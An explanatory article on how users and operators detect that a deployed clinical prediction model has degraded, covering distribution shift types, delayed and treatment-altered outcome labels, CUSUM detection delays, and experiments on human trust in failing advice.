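# How People Notice That a Deployed Decision-Support Model No Longer Fits Its Environment

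## What it means for a model to stop fitting its environment

A decision-support model is a computer program that offers a prediction or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to a person. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, and an organisation then applies it to new ones. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) report in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that most such models in health care are static, meaning that their formula stays the same until someone updates it. Patients, treatments, laboratory tests and record-keeping continue to change, so a model can lose accuracy without anyone altering it.

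The running example is a model used on a hospital ward. It uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk that the patient will die or need intensive care within a day, and flags the patient to a nurse if that risk exceeds 50%. The nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor, is the model's user. The hospital's data team, which keeps the model running and can retrain it or switch it off, is the operator.

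### A change in the cases, or in what they mean

Let x stand for all the information the model receives about a patient, and y for whether the patient deteriorates. P(x) is how often each kind of patient appears, and P(y|x) is the chance that a patient of kind x deteriorates. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use. Since the joint probability of a patient and an outcome is P(x) × P(y|x), a shift must involve a change in one or both of these factors.

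The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the distribution of labels given those inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so a patient with the same signs now calls for a different answer.

An invented example shows how each shift can affect the model. Suppose patients have calm, mixed or alarming signs, and the model flags only those with alarming signs. At launch, 10% of calm patients, 40% of mixed patients and 90% of alarming patients deteriorate, so the model is right about 90%, 60% and 90% of them, respectively. The table shows the results for 100 patients at launch and after each of three shifts.

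| | At launch | More alarming patients | More mixed patients | Alarming signs lose meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm / mixed / alarming patients | 70 / 10 / 20 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 70 / 10 / 20 |
| Chance of deteriorating in each group | 10% / 40% / 90% | 10% / 40% / 90% | 10% / 40% / 90% | 10% / 40% / 40% |
| Patients flagged | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct calls | 87 | 87 | 78 | 77 |

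When alarming patients become more common, the number of flags doubles but accuracy stays the same, because the model is exactly as accurate for alarming patients as for the calm ones they replaced. An increase in mixed patients is also a purely covariate shift, but the model then makes nine fewer correct predictions because outcomes for mixed patients are hard to predict. No other rule based on these signs would do better.

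The last column shows concept shift, which could happen if a new virus causes fever and fast breathing in people who mostly recover. Twelve of the 20 flags are now wrong, up from two at launch, but the inputs and the number of flags look the same as before. Losses of this size are realistic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates that several years of ageing led a model predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to miss one more case and raise seven more needless alerts per 100 intensive-care patients.

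If both kinds of shift happen together, an analyst can separate their effects by changing one thing at a time. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this split, where the loss is a measure of error such as the share of wrong calls:

change in average loss = (new mix, old relation − old mix, old relation) + (new mix, new relation − new mix, old relation)

The first bracket is the covariate part and the second is the concept part. Suppose mixed patients become more common while alarming signs lose their meaning. The ward model then gets 36 + 24 + 8 = 68 calls right, 19 fewer than before. Nine of those 19 are lost because the mix of patients changed, and ten because the relation between signs and outcomes changed.

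Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) point out in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that one can compare the old and new relation only for kinds of case that occur in both datasets, so they separately count the loss on cases that were rare or absent in training. Their example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because it has more people from groups that were already hard to predict, because people of the same demographics have different chances of a job there, or because it has groups that are rare in West Virginia. Reweighting the old data could help with the hard-to-predict groups, a changed relation may require freshly labelled data, and unfamiliar groups may require a survey aimed at them.

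Real events are hard to sort in this way. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off Epic Systems' widely used sepsis alert, soon after the hospital's first covid-19 patients arrived. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the shutdown to spurious alerts and a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* leaves room for another explanation. Even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward short of resources, and more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. If that explains the shutdown, Michigan's case would match the column where flags double and accuracy holds.

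Concept shift can also occur without a new disease. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that learns to associate a doctor's order for a lactate test with a high chance of sepsis. If the hospital then tells its doctors to order the test more often, an order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis, even though the patients are no different.

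The vocabulary is unsettled. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise it in 2012, but new terms have appeared since. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes "prior probability shift", a change in how common the outcome is, which also alters P(y|x). Other authors use the terms "virtual" and "real" drift. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) says that virtual drift does not harm a model but can set off false alarms. This understates the harm if "virtual" covers every change in P(x), as the example of the ward with more mixed patients shows.

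### Speed is one thing, signalling another

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) sorts changes by how they unfold over time. In a sudden change, one source of data replaces another at a single moment. In a gradual change, both sources are active for a while, and the new one supplies more and more of the cases. A stepwise or "incremental" change passes through many states, each so close to the last that an observer notices the change only over a long period. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds that this kind of change has no distinct boundary between old and new. In a recurring change, an earlier state returns at a time nobody can predict with certainty, as an influenza season might.

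Žliobaitė notes that early in a gradual change, the few cases of the new kind are easy to mistake for random noise, and that whether a change looks abrupt or gradual depends on the stretch of data examined. A decline over three weeks looks abrupt in a yearly audit but gradual to a nurse who works through it. Accuracy also need not follow the same course as the shift. If alarming patients slowly replace calm ones on the example ward, accuracy never falls.

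Signalling concerns what people can observe of a decline. The system or its operator may announce it. Outcomes may contradict the model's predictions. The outputs may look odd, for example when flags double overnight or a patient who is plainly well gets a high score. A decline is silent if the system does not announce it. A silent decline may still show in outcomes or odd outputs, or there may be no sign that a user would see.

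Either speed can go with either kind of signalling. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* collects cases that fill most of the combinations:

| | Event known in advance | Nothing announced |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | Hospitals changed from one diagnosis-coding standard to the next, and the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories jumped or fell by more than 20%. | An intensive-care unit switched its data software. The switch subtly altered how identical measurements entered the record, and a mortality model suddenly got worse. |
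| **Gradual** | A city hospital buys rural practices, and its mix of patients changes over the following months (a hypothetical case). | Statins came into wide use, and the predictions of a heart-disease model moved away from the true risks over the years. |

Advance notice of an event is less informative than notice of a decline in the model's performance. Staff who read that a new coding standard starts on Monday know that something will change, but not whether the model will be wrong more often. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe a more direct announcement in a surgical risk calculator, which displays a banner after an update to prepare users for different predictions and request that they report concerns.

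Whether a change is abrupt or gradual is a separate question from whether it is signalled or unsignalled, but studies can easily confuse the two. Suppose volunteers in a laboratory, who get the right answer after every case, notice a sudden drop in accuracy, while nurses on a ward, who rarely learn the outcomes, miss a slow decline. A researcher could not tell from this comparison whether speed or feedback made the difference, and would have to vary each while holding the other fixed.

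### What users and operators can see

Nurses can compare a flag with the patient in the bed. They may notice that the model keeps flagging people who are sitting up and eating, or that a colleague has started to fill in a form differently. But each nurse meets only a few of the patients, and may never learn what happened to someone who moved to another ward. The data team does not see the patients, but it can count flags, chart the inputs and eventually compare predictions with outcomes across the whole hospital.

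Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report mismatches between the model's output and their own judgement, along with small changes in practice that the IT department might miss. They ask governance committees to monitor accuracy and the distribution of diagnoses. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, write that hospitals have long relied by default on users' complaints to learn when a model needs maintenance. They would keep complaints as a last resort, because patients may come to harm before anyone notices and because users who do notice lose trust that is hard to win back. But Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that users may spot a failing tool before any automatic monitor does.

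On the example ward, both groups would quickly notice that the number of flags had doubled, though this doesn't affect accuracy. They wouldn't notice that alarming signs had lost their meaning until outcomes came back.

### Trust, reliance and two meanings of calibration

The harm a model's decline does depends on how users act on its advice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable, and treats reliance as behaviour. In its account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to action. Workload, lack of time and self-confidence can all intervene along the way. A nurse who no longer believes a model's flags may still call the doctor each time because hospital rules require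 it, so measuring only her reliance would not reveal her loss of trust.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. On the ward, a nurse who expects about 87 correct calls in 100 has well-calibrated trust at launch. Once the model gets only 77 right, the same expectation is overtrust. If she then hears of the failure and expects only 50, she distrusts the model.

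Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A nurse has poor resolution if her expectation slips from 87 to 85 while the model's performance falls to 77, because a large change in the model has produced only a small change in her trust.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A person whose trust is well calibrated can still do either. A nurse may know that the model is right 77 times in 100 without knowing which 77, and if she always follows it, she will follow wrong advice 23 times in 100.

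Statisticians use "calibration" for a property of the model itself. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 deteriorate. The ward model loses this calibration when it still gives alarming patients a 90% risk but only 40% of them deteriorate. A nurse who knows this and discounts the scores accordingly has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses "calibrated trust" in a different sense, to describe simulated clinicians who treat patients at a rate equal to the predicted risk.

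### Why the true answers are late, missing or altered

Establishing that a model's accuracy has fallen requires comparing its predictions with outcome labels, the true answers for each case. These labels are available only after the outcome is known, which takes a day on the example ward. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Labels for that model take a month, so its accuracy figures largely miss any decline in the past few weeks.

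Some labels never arrive. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn that their own count of readmissions may be too low because some patients go back to a different hospital. Missing labels do more damage when they depend on the model's output. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues point to verification bias, an old problem in evaluating diagnostic tests, where the test result influences who gets a biopsy and therefore whose true condition is learned. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a similar, so far theoretical, risk for sepsis models. A model may give a patient a low score simply because few test results exist, the reassured doctor puts off further tests, and the missed case can then be counted as a correct prediction. Some field evidence supports the first step. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the scores of a deployed model called BEACON fell as laboratory data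 went stale, so a falling score did not necessarily mean the patient was improving.

Labels are hardest to interpret when the model's own advice has altered them. In the ward at launch, 18 of the 20 flagged patients would deteriorate if nobody stepped in. If the nurses act on every flag and early treatment saves ten of the 18, eight flagged patients deteriorate and 12 flags look needless. The concept shift in the table produced the same count, so nobody could use the raw outcomes of flagged patients to tell an accurate model that is saving patients from one that has failed. More generally, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that if clinicians tend to treat patients with high scores, the observed share of correct flags will be too low and the observed share of correct low-risk predictions too high.

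The performance figure from before launch is not a fair baseline. Developers usually compute it from old records, and *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction in outcomes from using the model* (2020) points out that those records contain no alerts or nurses' responses to them. Retraining can make matters worse, because a model refitted to the outcomes of successfully treated patients may learn that alarming signs are harmless. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe this as "updating away useful signals".

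A hospital could withhold the model's advice from a random group of patients so that it doesn't affect their outcomes, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical considerations may restrict such groups. Or it could monitor only the patients whom clinicians chose not to treat. Those patients mostly have low scores, and the more clinicians trust the model, the fewer high-risk patients are among them. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone above a 50% predicted risk. This over-trust made their monitor much slower to detect a change in risk that was largest among high-risk patients, but the level of trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike.

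## How much evidence a decline leaves

People may be slow to notice a decline because they are distracted or have poor tools, or because the cases so far contain too little evidence for anyone to be sure. To tell these explanations apart, statisticians work out how fast an ideal observer could respond. This observer learns the outcome of every case immediately, remembers all of them, and never miscalculates. It also knows the model's accuracy before and after the decline, so it only has to work out whether the decline has begun.

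To choose a rule for detecting a decline, statisticians fix the average number of cases between false alarms while the model still works, then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay. They use this average because the probability of a false alarm, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, is not well defined when nothing is known about the time of the change. Speed alone is a poor measure, since anyone could raise the alarm at the first wrong call.

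That rule is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. *The CUSUM algorithm* (Granjon, 2014) traces it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. In 1971 Lorden proved that it has the shortest delay when false alarms are extremely rare, and Moustakides and Ritov later extended the proof to ordinary false-alarm rates. In these proofs, delay is the average over what happens after the decline, given the least favourable run of cases before it (*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, 2022).

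### A running score of right and wrong calls

Suppose a model's accuracy may fall from 90% to 50%. After each case, the observer asks how much more likely the result would be if the decline had already happened, and takes the natural logarithm of the answer. This is the log-likelihood ratio:

s = ln(probability of the result after the decline / probability before it)

A wrong call has a probability of 0.5 after the decline and 0.1 before it, so it scores ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61. A correct call scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. The observer adds each score to a running sum, puts the sum back to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold h:

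new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + s)

With a threshold of 5.93, four wrong calls in a row trigger an alarm. A mixed run takes longer. If the calls are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, the sum after each call is 1.61, 1.02, 2.63, 4.24, 3.65, 5.26, 6.87, and the alarm comes on the seventh call.

Without the reset, a good record would hide a later decline. A thousand cases at 90% accuracy would take the sum to about −368. After the fall to 50%, the sum would take about 720 more cases just to return to zero.

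### From the threshold to the delay

While the model still works, the average score per case is negative, and I0 denotes its size. After the decline the average score is positive, and I1 denotes that. Both are Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how easily data can tell one probability distribution from another. For the fall from 90% to 50%:

I0 = 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368

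I1 = 0.5 × 1.609 − 0.5 × 0.588 = 0.511

Basseville and Nikiforov, in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, give a general approximation for the average time to an alarm. It reduces here to two formulas:

mean number of cases to a false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / I0

mean detection delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / I1

If the observer allows one false alarm per 1,000 cases, the first formula gives a threshold h of 5.93 and the second gives a delay of 9.7 cases. For a fall from 90% to 85%, a wrong call scores only +0.41 and a correct one −0.06. I0 is then 0.0109 and I1 is 0.0122, so the threshold is 2.68 and the delay is about 140 cases. This fall is an eighth the size of the first, but each case provides only about a fortieth as much evidence.

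The formulas ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last wrong call usually carries the sum past the threshold. Basseville and Nikiforov warn that this can make the formulas inaccurate, and it does here. Counting the possible sequences of right and wrong calls shows that a threshold of 5.93 gives a false alarm about every 2,600 cases, not every 1,000, and a delay of nearly 12 cases. Lowering the threshold to 5 restores one false alarm per 1,000 cases and cuts the delay to just under 10, about what the formulas predict.

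The table gives approximate delays, in scored cases, for three levels of allowed false alarms. The middle column shows the delays for the concept shift on the example ward.

| One false alarm per | 90% to 50% | 87% to 77% | 90% to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 5 | 26 | 40 |
| 1,000 cases | 10 | 71 | 143 |
| 10,000 cases | 14 | 129 | 307 |

Making false alarms rarer always lengthens the delay, but the added delay is small when the fall is large. Making them a hundred times rarer adds nine cases to the delay for the fall to 50%, and about 270 for the fall to 85%. This is because the time to a false alarm grows roughly as e^h, where h is the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to h. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads rises from one in five to one in four. Raising the threshold from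 6 to 22 makes false alarms about nine million times rarer, by the formulas above, but the delay only about four times longer.

A shorter formula is common in this literature. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements by language models, argues that each case after the change supplies I1 units of evidence on average, and that a rule with γ cases between false alarms needs ln γ units before it can stop. The delay would then be at least ln γ / I1. The formula is a good guide to which quantities matter, but it holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 cases, it gives a minimum delay of 565 cases for the fall from 90% to 85%, four times the delay that CUSUM achieves.

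### Cases, days and missing outcomes

These delays are measured in scored cases. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that a delay of 60 samples lasts two months if one sample arrives each day and one second if 60 arrive each second. If the ward model scores 20 patients a day and every outcome comes back, the ideal observer takes about a week to detect the fall to 85%.

If only one case in 20 returns an outcome, detecting a decline takes 20 times as long. Detecting the fall to 50% then takes about 200 patients, or ten days, and detecting the fall to 85% takes about 2,900 patients, or nearly five months. The wait for each outcome adds to these delays. False alarms also become 20 times rarer per patient, so an observer could detect a decline somewhat sooner by accepting more false alarms. These figures assume that the returned outcomes are a random sample, which they often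 aren't when the model's output influences who gets a follow-up test.

The number of patients needed to detect a decline also depends on which cases are scored. Under concept shift, all the ward's extra errors are among flagged patients, where the share of correct flags falls from 90% to 40%. Someone who scores every call needs about 71 patients to detect this. Someone who scores only the flags, and allows the same one false alarm per 1,000 patients, needs about five flags, or 25 patients at 20 flags per 100. Scoring every call takes more patients because it includes the 80 in every 100 for whom nothing has changed. The advantage of scoring only flags depends on knowing where the new errors are, since this method would miss any among unflagged patients.

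### A slow fall

In a sudden decline, every case after the change carries the same evidence on average. In a slow one, the first cases carry almost none. Suppose accuracy falls by a small amount c with each case, so that it has fallen by c × i after i cases. For small falls, the evidence in one case is roughly the square of the fall divided by 2 × 0.09, where 0.09 = 0.9 × 0.1 is the variance of a right-or-wrong result at 90% accuracy. Adding this up over t cases gives

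total evidence ≈ c² × t³ / (6 × 0.09)

The observer can raise the alarm when the total reaches the threshold, so

delay ≈ (6 × 0.09 × h / c²)^(1/3)

In *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) prove a bound of this form for sensor readings with normally distributed noise and find it accurate in simulations.

The false-alarm formula above assumes a constant change, so a slow fall needs a different way to set h. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the mean time to a false alarm under CUSUM is at least e^h, and the same bound holds for a test built for a known slope. A threshold of 6.9 therefore gives at least about 1,000 cases between false alarms on average, and usually many more. The table compares a sudden fall with two slow ones at that threshold.

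| Decline from 90% | Scored cases to the alarm | Accuracy by then | Extra wrong calls by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points at once | 130 | 80% | 13 |
| Ten points per 1,000 cases | 720 | 83% | 26 |
| Ten points per 8,000 cases | 2,900 | 86% | 52 |

Because the slope c appears squared under a cube root, a decline one-eighth as steep makes the delay four times longer. When the alarm comes, accuracy has fallen only half as far, but the model has made twice as many extra errors. A slower decline therefore does more total harm before even a perfect observer can respond, although it does less harm per case.

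The comparison an observer makes matters more in a gradual decline than in a sudden one. At the slope of ten points per 1,000 cases, with 20 scored cases a day, each week's accuracy is 1.4 points below the last, but chance alone makes two consecutive weeks differ by about 3.6 points (one standard deviation). Someone who always compares this week with last week will see noise. After five weeks, though, accuracy is about seven points below its launch level, and that difference stands out. Cao and colleagues warn of the same problem in software that subtracts each reading from the next. The subtraction turns a slope into a constant shift, which is simpler to model, but it doubles the variance of the noise. When they tried it on simulated data from a wearing aircraft engine, the trend almost disappeared.

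### What inputs alone cannot show

When outcomes are scarce, people can monitor the model's inputs instead. This detects some shifts, but no test on inputs can detect every harmful one.

A test that uses only the model's inputs cannot detect the ward's concept shift. Accuracy falls by ten points, but the mix of patients, P(x), stays the same. The test's data therefore come from the same distribution before and after the decline, so it raises an alarm with the same probability in both periods. A test that gives false alarms in 5% of months before the decline will give alarms in 5% of months after it, and one that averages 1,000 cases to a false alarm will still average 1,000 cases to an alarm. In CUSUM terms, the divergence between the two periods is zero, so data from more patients would not help.

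The same argument applies to the model's own outputs. Its risk scores, number of flags, confidence scores and disagreement with another fixed model depend only on the inputs, so their distributions don't change either. Input tests can also raise false alarms. For example, if patients who look high-risk replace patients who look low-risk on the ward, the number of flags can double while accuracy stays the same.

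To do better, a monitor needs an extra assumption or some outcomes. For example, if the data team assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same, it can estimate accuracy by weighting each patient group's old accuracy by its new share. When mixed patients become more common on the ward, this gives the correct figure of 78%. After the concept shift, it gives 87%, which is ten points too high, and the team could not detect the error from the inputs.

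*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) relies on this assumption in a more elaborate method. The software compares the deployed model with alternatives that are about as accurate on the original data, and raises an alarm if they disagree with it unusually often on new cases. If the true relation between inputs and outcomes is fixed and is among the possible alternatives, any decline must increase the disagreement with at least one alternative. The converse, that more disagreement means a decline, is less secure. The paper's lemma for it requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the most the input distribution can have shifted and ε is the models' tolerated error. A shift of size κ can raise disagreement by at most κ, so that condition can never hold as written.

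Another assumption is that the model's probabilities are still calibrated. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that assumptions of this kind are hard to validate. On the ward, the concept shift destroys calibration among the patients who trigger the model's alarm. One could also assume that harmful changes usually disturb the inputs. For example, a virus that changes what a fever indicates will probably also bring in more patients with fevers. Under that assumption, an input alarm is a reason to look for a decline, but it cannot establish one.

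Zhang and colleagues use a few outcome labels instead. They have a second model guess the outcomes of the unlabelled cases, then use the labelled cases to measure how far those guesses misstate the error rate. If the guesses imply that 13% of the ward's calls are wrong, but the true error rate among the labelled patients is ten points higher than the guessed rate for those same patients, the corrected estimate is 23%. The method limits false alarms however poor the guesses are, but it still requires the labelled patients to be a random sample. Extra unlabelled cases can make the estimate steadier, but any evidence that P(y|x) has changed must come from the labelled patients.

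### What real observers lack

Users and operators seldom know the model's baseline accuracy. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) explains that if the sum drifts upward before any change, false alarms multiply unless the threshold is very large, and if it drifts downward after the change, detection takes very long. In a test set to detect a fall from 90% to 85%, the sum drifts upward when accuracy is below about 87.6% and downward when it is above. If the model was always 87% accurate on this ward, the test will give a false alarm about every 250 cases instead of every 1,000. If the model starts at 93% and falls to 88%, the same five-point loss takes about 350 cases to detect instead of 140.

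Detection takes longer when a test has to learn the baseline from incoming cases. In one simulated run by Granjon, a test that knew the mean and variance in advance detected a shift after 201 samples, while a version that had to estimate them took 278, even though it had 1,000 samples from before the change. A slow decline adds another problem because its early cases are included in the estimate of what is normal.

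The size of the coming fall is also usually unknown. Granjon advises setting the test for the most likely size, or for the smallest if several are possible. The figures here support this advice. A test set for a fall to 85% detects a fall to 50% in about 15 cases, compared with 10 for a test set for 50%. A test set for a fall to 50% needs about 230 cases to detect a fall to 85%, compared with 140 for a test set for 85%.

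CUSUM requires the observer to remember only the current sum, but she must update it correctly after every case. A nurse is unlikely to do that, and may instead judge the model by the last few patients she remembers. Ten cases contain an average of 1 wrong call at 90% accuracy and 1.5 at 85%, so she can notice a collapse in accuracy this way but is unlikely to notice a small decline. If she takes in only a random half of the outcomes, she takes twice as long to detect a decline. Her baseline will also be wrong if she notices wrong calls more readily than correct ones.

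Outcomes that the model's advice has changed distort the evidence of a decline most. On the example ward, successful treatment alone cuts the share of flags that look correct from 90% to 40%. If the data team takes its baseline from records made before launch, a CUSUM test will raise an alarm after about five flags, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

The team could take a new baseline after launch that includes the effect of treatment. But if alarming signs later stop being predictive, and treatment still saves the same share of patients, the share of flags that look correct falls only from 40% to about 18%. With the same allowance of one false alarm per 1,000 patients, the detection delay rises from about five flags to about 22, because successful treatment removes much of the difference in apparent accuracy between a working model and a failing one.

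## Experiments with large, abrupt declines

When a model falls from 90% to 50% correct, an ideal observer needs about ten scored cases to detect the decline. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested people with declines of this size and larger. Volunteers decide a series of cases with a computer's advice, and at some point the advice becomes much worse. In most of these experiments, the volunteers learn the right answer seconds after each decision, so late or missing outcomes explain little of any delay in noticing the decline.

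Depending on the experiment, researchers record whether people follow the advice, ask how much they trust it, or ask them to estimate the chance that the next recommendation will be right. Researchers rarely ask participants whether the adviser has changed.

### Chess advice that fails after 20 puzzles

*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles after three practice puzzles. For each puzzle, players chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final move. They then received feedback on the final move and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. For one group, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The other group had the less reliable AI first. The description mentions no warning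 of the change.

Players got feedback only on their final move, so they saw direct evidence of a bad suggestion only if they followed it. If they kept their own move, they had to guess whether the suggested one was good. As a result, the players who relied most on the advice got the clearest evidence that it had failed. In the other group, where the adviser started out bad, players who gave up on it could easily miss its improvement.

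Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed these data with the Resilience Stress Test, which divides people's performance after a decline in the advice by their performance before it, then reports the deepest loss, the average loss and any recovery. In the declining group, the share of good final moves was 0.696 in puzzles 11 to 20, 0.208 in puzzles 21 to 25 and 0.328 in puzzles 26 to 30. Performance fell by 70% at its lowest point and averaged 38.5% of its earlier level over the last ten puzzles. The moves players chose before seeing any advice showed no comparable drop, so harder puzzles or tiredness are unlikely explanations.

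Someone who accepted every suggestion would also have made about 20% good moves after the change. But the players may not have been careless. A CUSUM test for a fall from 80% to 20% good suggestions adds one point for each bad suggestion and subtracts one for each good one. With the alarm set at three points, the test gives a false alarm about every 135 puzzles and detects the fall after 4.5 puzzles on average. At five points, it gives a false alarm about every 2,300 puzzles and takes nearly eight puzzles on average to detect the fall. A cautious player would therefore probably not have been sure of the change within the first five puzzles after it.

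The later rise to 0.328 fits that timing, and Liu's 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.052 to 0.188. But part of the gain may be luck, because at 20% accuracy only two of the last ten suggestions would be good, and performance in each half depends on where those two fall.

Liu calculated individual recovery for the 48 players in the declining group who had made at least 30% good moves before the decline. Only four of them (8.3%) were back to 90% of their own earlier level in the last five puzzles. The other 44 may still have noticed the change, because their earlier level included the help of a good adviser. A player who spotted the change at once and ignored every later suggestion could have recovered only if she played almost as well alone as with good advice. The measure is also coarse, since a player with an average baseline of about 70% needed four good moves out of five to count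 as recovered.

Liu also tried all 20 earlier puzzles as the baseline, which raised the share of performance kept to 44.3%. That implies that about 60% of final moves were good over the first 20 puzzles, but only about 51% over the first ten. Players may have needed some experience with the good adviser before making full use of it, in which case the advice failed when their reliance was near its peak. The first ten puzzles may also have been harder.

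The Resilience Stress Test has a second form for studies in which wrong advice is scattered among correct advice, with no lasting decline. It compares people's accuracy before and after they see wrong advice. Liu applied it to a study of 244 people making judgements about art, where accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. In a study of 223 people with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology, it fell from 51% to 44%. Participants in the art study who held up better against wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (correlation −0.42). People who ignore most advice are protected from a decline even if they don't notice it.

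### Sudden switches in a ship-classification task

A chess player's final move reflects both her belief about the adviser and her own skill. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) also asked participants what they believed about their adviser, a computer. The participants, psychology volunteers at the University of Western Australia, used a set of rules to sort vessels on a map into six types. For each vessel, they chose a type, rated their confidence in that choice, saw the computer's classification, and accepted or rejected it.

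The screen then showed the correct answer next to the participant's and the computer's, so participants learned whether the advice was right even when they had rejected it. On the same screen, they used a slider to estimate the probability that the computer's next classification would be correct. The table shows how the computer's true reliability changed in the two experiments.

| Condition | Vessels 1–40 | 41–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
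|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start high | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Start low | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

The researchers did not warn participants about the switches. In the three drop conditions, they told participants at the start that the computer's past performance indicated 90% reliability, which gave them a baseline. Participants in the other conditions had to learn a baseline from the cases.

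In a separate experiment with the same task, Hutchinson and colleagues gave one group a computer that was 90% reliable and another group one that was 60% reliable. After 40 vessels, both computers became 75% reliable. Over the remaining 80 vessels, both groups' estimates of reliability moved towards 75% but did not reach it. Participants had also underestimated the computer's reliability at the start.

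Across the experiments, average estimates followed the true reliability with a lag. Scarce evidence cannot explain all of this lag. By the CUSUM formulas, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 cases would take about 6 vessels to detect the fall from 90% to 30%, 10 for the fall to 50% and 25 for the fall to 70%, and each low phase lasted 40 vessels. The slider may explain part of the gap between estimates and true reliability, because it returned to 50% before every judgement and people tend to stay near the first number they see. That would lower estimates of a 90% reliable computer and make people seem slower to notice a return to high reliability than they were.

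### The weight of the latest error

Hutchinson and colleagues also found that participants gave lower estimates immediately after the computer had been wrong. Psychologists call this extra weight on the latest events a recency effect. It helps after a lasting change, because the computer's earlier successes are then of little use for predicting whether its next answer will be right. However, it makes people react to chance variation when reliability is stable.

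In these experiments, participants even expected less of the computer after an error when it was about to become more accurate. They didn't know that the researchers had fixed the number of correct classifications in each block of vessels. In the 90% phases of the drop conditions, exactly nine in every ten were correct, so after one error the computer was certain to be right for the rest of that block.

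Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied only when an error came and how serious it was. They asked 364 people to play a military operator or a social-media moderator and look at 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random position. The paper describes no feedback step, so participants had to spot the error by comparing the AI's label with the picture. They rated their trust once, after the last image, from 1 to 5.

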